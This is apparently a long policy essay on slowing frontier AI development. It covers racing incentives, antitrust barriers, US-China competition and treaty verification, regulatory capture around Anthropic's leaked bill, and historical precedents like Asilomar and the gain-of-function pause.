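A earns $15 billion more by racing, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both race and earn $30 billion each, instead of the $45 billion each would earn if neither raced.

Now suppose a law imposes a $20 billion fine for racing, and inspectors always catch offenders. If B slows down, A earns 40 by racing and 45 by slowing down. If B races, A earns 10 by racing and 15 by slowing down. Both companies prefer to slow down, so neither pays the fine and both earn more than they did when both raced. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law that restricts it while refusing to slow down alone.

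A higher risk of catastrophe can also change a company's best choice. If the chance of catastrophe were 60% with one company racing and 70% with both, A would earn 32 by racing against a slow rival, less than the 45 it would earn by slowing down too. But if B raced, A would still do better by racing, earning 15 rather than 8. With these payoffs, each company would slow down if it trusted the other to do so.

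*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models competition between two companies that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety improves at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company's technology gets ahead of it. The companies race when the danger is low but hold back when it is high, even without government intervention, because a disaster would end their profits too. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

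Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a company can hide a new model before releasing it, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is another reason to let outside evaluators see internal models. Restraint also depends on companies recognising the danger, and companies that think the danger is low are the most likely to race.

### What a common rule achieves

Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors (2026) found that when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of it into speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) discusses this result and uses the takeoff scenario from Gan's earlier work to estimate how strong the pressure to favor speed might be. The estimate assumes that three companies compete for commercial leadership and that a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins them all.

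For the industry as a whole, a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least *r*, the cost of receiving its earnings a month later. A racing company demands a much larger reduction:

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

Here *N* is the number of companies, *κ* is how strongly a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With three companies, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 7.5% and *π* at one half, the result is about 8.3%, or 33 times what the industry would require. Most of it comes from the contest for the prize, and the rest from each company counting only a third of the hazard it adds.

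In this version of the model, if one of the three companies almost stops capability research, its rivals cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule holding all three companies to the same low level lowers the chance to 6%. But that rule would stretch the takeoff from 18 months to 69, which a government worried about foreign rivals would be unlikely to accept. If the delay is limited to a year, the best common rule leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

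Gan also compares safety requirements with speed limits. If every company had to spend 25% of its compute on safety but faced no speed limit, the companies would race harder, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Adding a common speed limit would lower it to 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race.

These results assume that the race is as intense as in the scenario, and they don't test that assumption. Gan chose the value of a head start so that racing companies would spend half their compute on research, and left out the money they earn from customers during the race. With a starting risk of 25%, a racing company would accept a month's delay in exchange for a hazard reduction of 1.7%. That is about seven times the industry's figure, instead of 33 times.

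*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. A game can't reproduce the pressures on a chief executive, but the result suggests that the company in second place may find a slowdown hardest to accept.

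### Why a voluntary agreement may be illegal

The companies could try to escape the race by agreeing to slow down. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

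A company may delay its own model, and companies can usually share safety research or warn each other about attacks. The antitrust risk is much greater if they agree on release dates or on how much compute to use for research, because customers would get worse products than they would under competition. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, because antitrust law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

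In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs will need more evidence than essays in favour of slower development, because similar public statements don't by themselves prove an agreement.

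Government permission could take several forms:

- **Guidance.** The Justice Department can say that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan. Companies would get some reassurance, but customers could still sue.
- **Rule of reason.** Under an existing law on cooperative research, courts already apply this test to qualifying joint ventures and standards work. A pacing agreement might not qualify.
- **Exemption.** Congress could protect a defined agreement from both government and private lawsuits.
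- **A binding speed limit.** If a federal law sets the pace, companies don't need to agree on one. They only have to obey.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so they can coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Judging by the headline, the administration objects that the companies want protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debated whether genuine safety cooperation needs an exemption.

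A broad antitrust exemption seems hard to justify when a narrow one would do. Congress could exempt only agreements to limit frontier research and to share the evidence needed to check those limits. It could exclude prices and customers, require an official to attend the meetings, and let the exemption expire after a year or two. A legal limit on the speed of development would be better still, because it would also bind companies that didn't want to join an agreement.

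### The lead over China

Congress can regulate every American company but not Chinese ones. A Lawfare article criticising the idea of a race that America must win at all costs cites examples from both parties. The Republican senator Ted Cruz said America should beat China through innovation, not European-style regulation. The Democrat Chuck Schumer warned that falling behind on AI would mean falling behind everywhere.

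The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead, and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Catching up takes longer than the lead itself because the follower learns less from the leader as the gap closes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this by treating the follower's speed as the sum of its own research and what it learns from the leader. In this model, a one-year catch-up time implies that about 80% of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader if the lead is six months, 94% if it is four months, and 58% if it is eight. No one has measured the actual share.

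Other estimates vary, partly because they measure different things. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, thought that a Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap between Chinese models and their competitors at up to nine months. Anthropic thinks that a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible by 2028 if the United States and its allies stop chip smuggling and the copying of American models, though it would benefit commercially from both measures. In July the Chinese company Moonshot claimed that its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

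tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the current gap matters less than what would happen to it if American companies slowed down. They separate China's own compute, talent and data from what its companies get from the United States, through smuggled chips, spying or *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's answers. If most Chinese progress depends on these American sources, a slower American frontier will slow China too.

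The AI Futures Project makes the same argument for domestic pacing, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. *America First*, an essay from August, extends the argument to open models from the rest of the world. Its author relies on a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech and does not know how confident Leech would be in it.

Some rules that slow AI development would help foreign competitors catch up. A research-model lag, for example, would make an American company wait before using its newest model for its own research. A Chinese company could buy access to that model, distil it and use the copy for research before the wait ended. In Gan's two-country scenario, the lag and the monthly risk ceiling reduce the danger from American AI but raise the danger worldwide. Both cause most of their delay late in the takeoff, when AI is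 already very capable and the follower can catch up. Compute floors spread the delay more evenly.

### Chips and stolen weights

The United States first imposed restrictions on particular Chinese companies. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips more broadly, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), the controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, but Chinese developers adapted with more efficient models and software, and with chips that complied with the rules.

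Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. Parrack concludes that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage is in compute, which is worth years, rather than in a research lead of a few months.

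Whether the American company could keep pace while slowing down depends on the rule. Suppose the Chinese company spends half its compute on research. The American company could match that with about 14% of its own, so a 15% cap would leave the two roughly level. If strict compute floors left only 5% for research, the American company would work at about 60% of its rival's speed. It would still start with a lead, and the rival would have less to copy, but even a large compute advantage wouldn't let it keep pace under every speed limit. The advantage would also shrink if China pooled its companies' chips in one project or if export controls failed.

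A lead in AI is of little use if a rival can steal the model weights. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Parrack, citing a 2024 RAND report, argues that AI companies are not on track to withstand attacks by a state and would probably need government help. A slowdown gives them time to improve their security. It might also reduce their speed less than it seems to, because OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

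China may not be trying to build superintelligence as fast as possible. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing in other areas of AI progress, influenced by industry constraints and government policy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China's strategy is to accept models one or two years behind America's and put them into robots, drones and weapons sooner. If so, an American slowdown is less dangerous than the race argument suggests. But a government that doesn't expect superintelligence has less reason to sign a treaty against it, and might change its mind if the United States stopped.

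### The September summit

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington two weeks after American AI executives called for pacing AI development. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, similar to a nuclear hotline, and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. Neither announcement included a commitment to limit development.

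*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, a more cautious message than Trump's repeated dismissals of the danger. China's official position therefore leaves room for talks about loss of control, though it doesn't endorse slower development. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that some experts considered the summit important, despite the lack of major breakthroughs, because its working groups could prevent problems from escalating.

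A hotline could help if AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other and the victim suspected the attack was deliberate. It can't verify a slowdown, but the dialogue between the two governments could prepare for one. IFP recommends using that dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to develop verification measures, which would be useful even if the governments never agreed to slow down.

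### A treaty against premature superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that goes much further. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until developers can do so safely, which could take decades. MIRI, a nonprofit, considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with today's methods.

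The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The limit of 10²⁴ is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. People could keep using existing models.

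To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to find the world's AI chips. Governments would combine sales records, intelligence, electricity use, inspections and tips from whistleblowers to locate existing chips, and would track new ones from the few factories that make them. Anyone whose chips had more computing power in total than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need roughly two to five years to reach the banned level, so a small unmonitored group couldn't easily break the rule by itself.

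Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips to check whether people were training models or only running them. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some of the inspections. If neither side trusted the monitoring, each could disconnect its chips and let the other confirm it, though both would then lose the use of existing AI as well.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the compute limit useless. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Few people can advance the most capable AI, so a rival might notice if many of them left to join a secret programme. Countries that refused to take part would face export controls and sanctions, and the treaty's members could disrupt a project to build superintelligence.

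Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead, risk exposing secrets and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist. They thought their design would be technically sufficient in 2025, but that progress in AI could weaken it. The restrictions on research rely mainly on watching people, and by autumn 2026 AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably.

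### Catching a secret advance in time

A country will keep to a pause only if cheating doesn't pay. In Gan's example, each country gets a value of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if the other side discovers it in time and restarts, both are back to 1.0. Cheating stops paying when the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%, since

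0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5

Even then, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two-thirds of the time. A government needs much better monitoring to protect itself against reckless rivals as well as calculating ones.

The time available to catch a cheater shrinks as chips accumulate. In Gan's example, a follower at the start of the pause would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier. This falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Monitoring therefore has to become faster and more expensive, and after 18.9 months it costs more than a country gains from the agreement. If monitoring costs half as much, this happens after 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never works.

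This is a serious problem for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's international proposal, because the plan includes a five-year pause. Gan's dates are only illustrations, because nobody knows how much a country would give up for control over AI. The dates also depend on the assumption that overtaking a frozen rival is a decisive victory. In the same scenario, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader for a while but still doesn't reach the most capable AI first. Limiting new chips during the pause would help keep the window from shrinking.

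### How governments could lose the option to slow down

A government that doesn't want to restrain AI today may want to later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, examines what could make restraint impossible by then. The table groups the main developments by how hard Barnett thinks they would be to reverse.

| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new methods that need far less compute; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
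| Difficult | Chips in unknown locations; more widespread chip production; training split across many small sites; society's dependence on AI |
| Possible | Sabotage of chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; refusal of international inspections; weak enforcement |

Restraint becomes much harder once a dangerous model exists, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run, so governments would have to watch small clusters as well as large data centres. Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because no country could prove to its rivals that it had destroyed every copy.

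How long a compute limit stays useful depends on how fast algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the highest rate, a capability that takes 3.6 × 10²⁷ calculations today would take 10²⁴ in two years. A government may therefore have many years to act or very few, and Barnett recommends caution because the point of no return may pass without anyone recognising it.

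Governments could keep the option open by recording where large numbers of chips are, keeping new ones in data centres that inspectors can monitor, and testing monitoring methods with rival countries. They would also have to stop companies from creating or releasing models that are too dangerous to contain. The chip measures would cost relatively little now and would support a mild speed limit as well as a full halt. Preventing dangerous models could cost much more, because Barnett includes models that substantially help to build dangerous successors. Today's best internal models may be close to doing that, so governments may already have lost some of the time they had to act.

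### Starting at home or with a treaty

In Plan A, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. By August the AI Futures Project thought it might be better to start with domestic regulation and expand internationally later, because the US government could impose a simple form of pacing with almost no preparation. A treaty could take years to negotiate, and both sides would keep racing in the meantime.

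Gan's scenario suggests that the leading country loses little by pausing first, but only for about a year. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80%. A 12-month pause with continued safety research cuts it to 29% if only the leader pauses, and to 27% if both do. After 12 months, the follower overtakes a leader that is still pausing alone. A joint pause can continue, and after 24 months it lowers the chance to 7%.

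These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country safely reaches the most capable AI, perhaps because that country can then protect the rest of the world. If the other country's AI stays dangerous until it also safely reaches that level, even the 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. In that case, a treaty would have to improve safety in both countries, and a pause followed by another race would achieve very little.

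Slowing down first has a diplomatic drawback for the United States, because China could benefit without promising anything in return. The United States could reduce this problem by setting an expiry date and offering to extend the slowdown if China accepted inspections. Meanwhile, American inspectors would gain experience in accounting for chips and telling training apart from ordinary use, which would make it easier to offer China a treaty that both sides could check. The treaty would still need to bring in other countries. Scher and colleagues expect that without worldwide enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years.

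## Who gains power under strict rules

Any rule strong enough to slow frontier AI also gives somebody power over a very valuable technology. The leading AI companies might shape the rules to keep competitors out. Governments might use their control over compute for purposes unrelated to safety.

### How rules can protect the leaders

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the officials meant to regulate it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major American airline in 40 years. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares capture to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic copies.

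Fixed costs are the simplest way for rules to favour large companies. If testing, audits and reports cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while a company with $100 million would spend 20% and might stop building models.

A slowdown could protect the leading companies even if compliance cost nothing, because challengers have to improve faster than the leaders to catch up. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) adds that a voluntary slowdown could delay stricter laws, such as the ban on superintelligence proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders, and let companies focus on profits. It also suggests that companies could use a safety pause as an excuse if their models had stopped improving. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which counts against that suspicion.

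Karpf criticized Amodei's September essay as self-interested. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but thinks all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and had already adopted the testing and auditing it wanted the government to require of them. Amodei was also not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's share sale, which went ahead in November.

### Small companies and open models

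The usual reply is that the rules can exempt small developers. If the $20 million cost applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, each would spend less than 4% of its revenue on it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and only five to ten American firms make them. A company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford to test it too. In an August post preserved by The Code, the author, apparently Amodei, says Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and give small ones an advantage.

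Some rules that limit the speed of AI development would favor smaller companies. Under California's SB 27, a startup below the size threshold could use a frontier company's newest model for AI research immediately, while the company that built the model would have to wait. Lifland and colleagues consider this a loophole because the startup's results may reach the large company, but it would appeal to anyone worried about monopoly.

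Exemptions are less help to a medium-sized company that is trying to join the frontier. It crosses the threshold at about the time it becomes a serious competitor to the leaders, and fixed costs are still a bigger burden for it than for them. Legislators could reduce this disadvantage by phasing in duties as a company grows.

How a law limits compute also affects which companies gain power. If every company may use 15% of its compute for capability research, the one with the most chips can still do the most research. The same absolute limit for everyone would let smaller rivals catch up. An allowance based on each company's past spending would be the worst for competition, because it would preserve today's ranking.

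Strict rules are harder to meet for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. A closed model might pass because its developer monitors users and can close their accounts, while an open model would have to be safe even after strangers had removed its safeguards. The same test could therefore effectively ban the most capable open models.

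According to an open letter that Willison quotes, relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, backed the letter, and Google and OpenAI eventually signed it, but Anthropic declined. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) summarises comments from online critics of Amodei's June essay, who thought Anthropic was making it harder for other companies to succeed as it had.

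Strict rules would burden open models more than closed ones, and Anthropic would gain commercially from having fewer open competitors. But there is also a safety reason for the extra burden, because nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous after its release. A fair law would apply a strict test only to models with dangerous abilities and leave the rest of open development alone.

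### Anthropic's leaked bill

In the autumn, Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger would also have to be that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

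The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from *not* blocking it.

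Under Anthropic's draft, AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would also override frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would override many of the same laws, but Hashim considers it much stronger on evaluators and on blocking models. He thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions on company security, failures of containment and automated research.

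After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* explaining that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language. Amodei said on 7 December that he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

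The draft doesn't fit the usual account of regulatory capture very well. A company that wants to keep out competitors would ask for strict, expensive rules. The draft had lenient audits and a blocking power that officials could rarely use, which would have benefited every frontier company. Self-interest can still explain the draft as an attempt to gain protection from the government.

### Telling self-interest from concern

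A selfish market leader and a sincere one might both ask for rules that bind everybody, so the request alone is poor evidence of either motive. Better evidence comes from situations in which they would behave differently.

One case is when safety measures hurt Anthropic more than its rivals. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Its delayed training run is an example, although research continued during the delay, which reduced the loss. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) emphasizes how short the 14-day delay was by comparing it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

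Investors didn't seem alarmed by the wait or the training delay either. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced both. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may simply like a company that looks responsible. A large, lasting fall in the share price after a safety measure would be better evidence that the measure was costly.

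A company's private proposals are also informative. In June, Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). The draft it circulated a few months later would have blocked many of those laws in exchange for a federal law that safety advocates considered weak. In November, Amodei returned to a stronger position. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should primarily be a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance shouldn't protect companies from liability.

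The private draft deserves more weight than either public statement, because Anthropic didn't write it to impress the public. It counts against the company, though poor supervision of the team might explain it. A better test will come in 2027, when outsiders can compare what Anthropic's lobbyists ask Congress for with what Amodei wrote. It would be evidence of sincerity if Anthropic publicly supported a strict bill it didn't draft, or if it still supported a slowdown after losing its lead.

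Legislators don't have to determine a company's motives before they act, because a company may profit from a good rule or sincerely propose a bad one. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) argues that the government should regulate AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In practice, this means publishing drafts early and asking smaller companies, open-weight developers and independent experts how the rules would affect them.

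### A state that controls the chips

Hashim reads the leaked draft as the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. The government's use of export controls in June had already led Anthropic to withdraw two models. A government with authority over all large-scale compute could do much more damage.

Because AI chips are a general-purpose technology, inspectors who want to distinguish dangerous uses from harmless ones may have to look at what people are computing. Supporters of strict control sometimes compare the chips to uranium, but inspectors can track uranium without watching the homes and factories that use nuclear electricity. A government could use this monitoring of chips to spy on opponents or to cut off a company that had offended it. It could also exempt its own military projects and end up as the only owner of the most capable AI.

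Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials who might refuse to obey. If AI could do their work, an authoritarian government might become impossible to remove. That would also be an irreversible catastrophe, so a policy that prevents an AI takeover could still increase the total risk if it made such a government more likely.

Suppose that strict controls reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 10%. If permanent dictatorship is equally bad, the controls stop being worthwhile once they add about an 11% chance of it in the cases where no takeover happens, since

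0.90 × (1 − 0.11) ≈ 0.80

If strict controls would reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 5% to 2%, the most political risk worth accepting in exchange is about 3%. People who think the danger from AI is small should therefore accept much less political risk to reduce it than people who think the danger is large.

Only the *added* chance of dictatorship counts in this calculation, because a government or company that won the race to superintelligence without any controls might also gain enough power to rule permanently. Extra time would help others prevent that. The added chance also depends on how severe the controls are. Capping the research compute of about five companies gives a government far less power than deciding who may own a small cluster of chips, so an argument against the second policy is not an argument against the first.

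### Safeguards on regulators

The AI Futures Project concedes that its preferred rule, a limit on estimated risk, is "less robust to government malice and/or incompetence" than simpler rules, such as a compute limit that applies equally to every frontier company. An official could take a bribe to ignore a violation of a compute limit, but other people could check the records and prove it. If an assessor gives a low risk estimate to a company they favor, the bias may be impossible to prove.

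An incompetent regulator could do harm even if it isn't corrupt. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks called Amodei's proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the US offices that issue driving licences, and warned of long waits for testing and approval. This is a fair objection to a rule that requires approval from an understaffed regulator, but it has little force against a fixed waiting period, which ends on a known date even if nobody has started the review.

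Defined procedures make abuse harder by setting in advance what officials may consider. In his June essay, Amodei proposed that officials be able to block models only over four specified dangers, with protection against political favouritism. If officials also have to publish their reasons, a company can compare its treatment with its rivals'. Officials may have to keep some details of weapons or security flaws secret, but a judge can read those in private.

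Court review protects companies better when the government has to win in court before it acts, as in Anthropic's draft, but a dangerous model could stay in use during the case. A compromise would let officials suspend a model for perhaps ten days and require a judge's approval for any longer suspension. The judge should weigh the harm of suspending a safe model against the harm of leaving a dangerous one in use.

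An expiry date forces a legislature to decide whether a power is still necessary. But companies may try to wait the law out, or a temporary political majority may let it lapse just when the danger is growing. Congress could reduce these risks by letting the strongest emergency powers expire quickly and making the reporting duties permanent.

Dividing powers prevents one captured or malicious office from controlling the whole process. One body could set the limits, another could measure compliance, and a court could impose penalties. Anthropic's draft would have let only the Commerce Department seek a federal block on a model, and would have barred other agencies and officials from suspending one. If states keep their own powers, they can act when the federal government won't. But if any one of several bodies can block a model, a company has more officials to fear. Requiring two bodies to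 agree protects the company better but makes it easier for a dangerous model to stay in use.

The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems as auditors, which could also limit what inspectors learn about ordinary users, because an AI auditor's memory can be wiped after it checks private records. All these safeguards work best against bias, error and ordinary corruption. They are much weaker against a government that ignores its courts, which is a good reason not to build a more powerful system of control than the danger requires.

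### Which rules leave officials the least discretion

| Rule | What officials still have to judge | Room for favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| All compute must serve customers | Whether a customer is really independent | Very low |
| Ceiling on training compute | How to count calculations, and when to lower the ceiling | Low |
| Fixed research-model lag | What counts as AI research | Low |
| Cap on research compute | How to classify each use of compute | Low to moderate |
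| Permission on listed grounds | Whether the company's reports, evaluator and tests were adequate | Moderate |
| Permission based on a safety case | Whether the whole argument is convincing | High |
| Risk ceiling | How likely a catastrophe is | High |

The ratings assume that the law itself sets the numbers. If an agency can change them at will, even a compute cap gives officials a lot of power, though they would still have to apply the same number to every company.

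Westover prefers fixed limits for now, partly because there is no agreed standard for a good safety case, so regulators might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. He suggests stopgaps such as a six-month lag or a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research. These rules are crude because they leave officials little to decide.

A rule that leaves regulators too little discretion can also become useless as AI changes. Anthropic's draft would never have allowed the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for a safe model, so each new standard would have required an act of Congress. SB 27 combines fixed limits with some discretion. Besides its cap and lag, from July 2027 it would let California's Office of Emergency Services limit the pace of AI in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. Only the attorney general could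 enforce the law, by asking for court orders and fines.

This arrangement divides power fairly well, but its checks on companies' compute figures are weak. Lifland and colleagues note that the bill requires no independent check of those figures until October 2028, and that the regulator can't audit them in the meantime. Each company could also choose how to measure its computing power, and those with a wider mix of chips would have more ways to make the share they use for research look small. Requiring all companies to use the same method would remove that advantage for the largest ones without giving officials more power to choose between companies.

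## What pauses and licensing did in other technologies

Slowing down a valuable technology is fairly common. Grace lists medical research, nuclear energy and early genetic engineering among the fields that seem to have advanced much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. These examples show that restraint happens, but not whether it did any good. Four cases have enough history to examine whether a pause produced rules, whether the rules caused delay, whether safety improved, and whether the work moved elsewhere.

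### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one such experiment attracted entrepreneurs and also alarmed scientists, who feared that cancer-causing or drug-resistance genes could escape the laboratory.

In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues at MIT. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, they recommended a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments and a federal committee to draft guidelines. They published their request in *Science* on 26 July and called for an international conference to assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,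 1973-1980*.

The conference took place seven months later, in February 1975, at Asilomar in California. About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and others, agreed on precautions that let research resume. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia traces the federal guidelines of 1976 to this meeting. In those guidelines, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, required stronger containment for riskier experiments and prohibited a few.

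The guidelines caused some delay, and some work moved to avoid it. In 1978 a Harvard team took its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a high-containment laboratory in England, because it had no suitable facility at home. The start-up Genentech used synthetic DNA, which the strictest requirements didn't cover, and produced human insulin first.

Nobody has traced an epidemic to the gene-cloning experiments that worried Berg's group. That is weak evidence that the precautions worked, because the danger may have been small all along. NIH came to think that most of the experiments posed little danger and relaxed the rules within a few years.

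The guidelines have lasted half a century. In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards but reduce the paperwork for low-risk research. The policy would also apply to privately funded experiments at any institution that receives NIH money.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Around 2011, two teams altered a deadly bird flu virus so it could spread between mammals. People usually call such experiments *gain-of-function research*, though the term also covers a lot of harmless work. Supporters hope to learn how viruses might evolve, so governments can prepare. Critics fear that an altered virus could infect a laboratory worker and start a pandemic. In 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and flu samples and found forgotten vials of smallpox, which made the critics' fears harder to dismiss.

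On 17 October 2014, the US government paused federal funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or easier for mammals to spread through the air. It also asked researchers with other funding to stop such work voluntarily, according to BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014).

The government exempted more than a third of the affected projects from the pause. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022) says that it initially affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions. When the pause ended, NIH's director, Francis Collins, gave higher figures of 21 paused and 10 exempted, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

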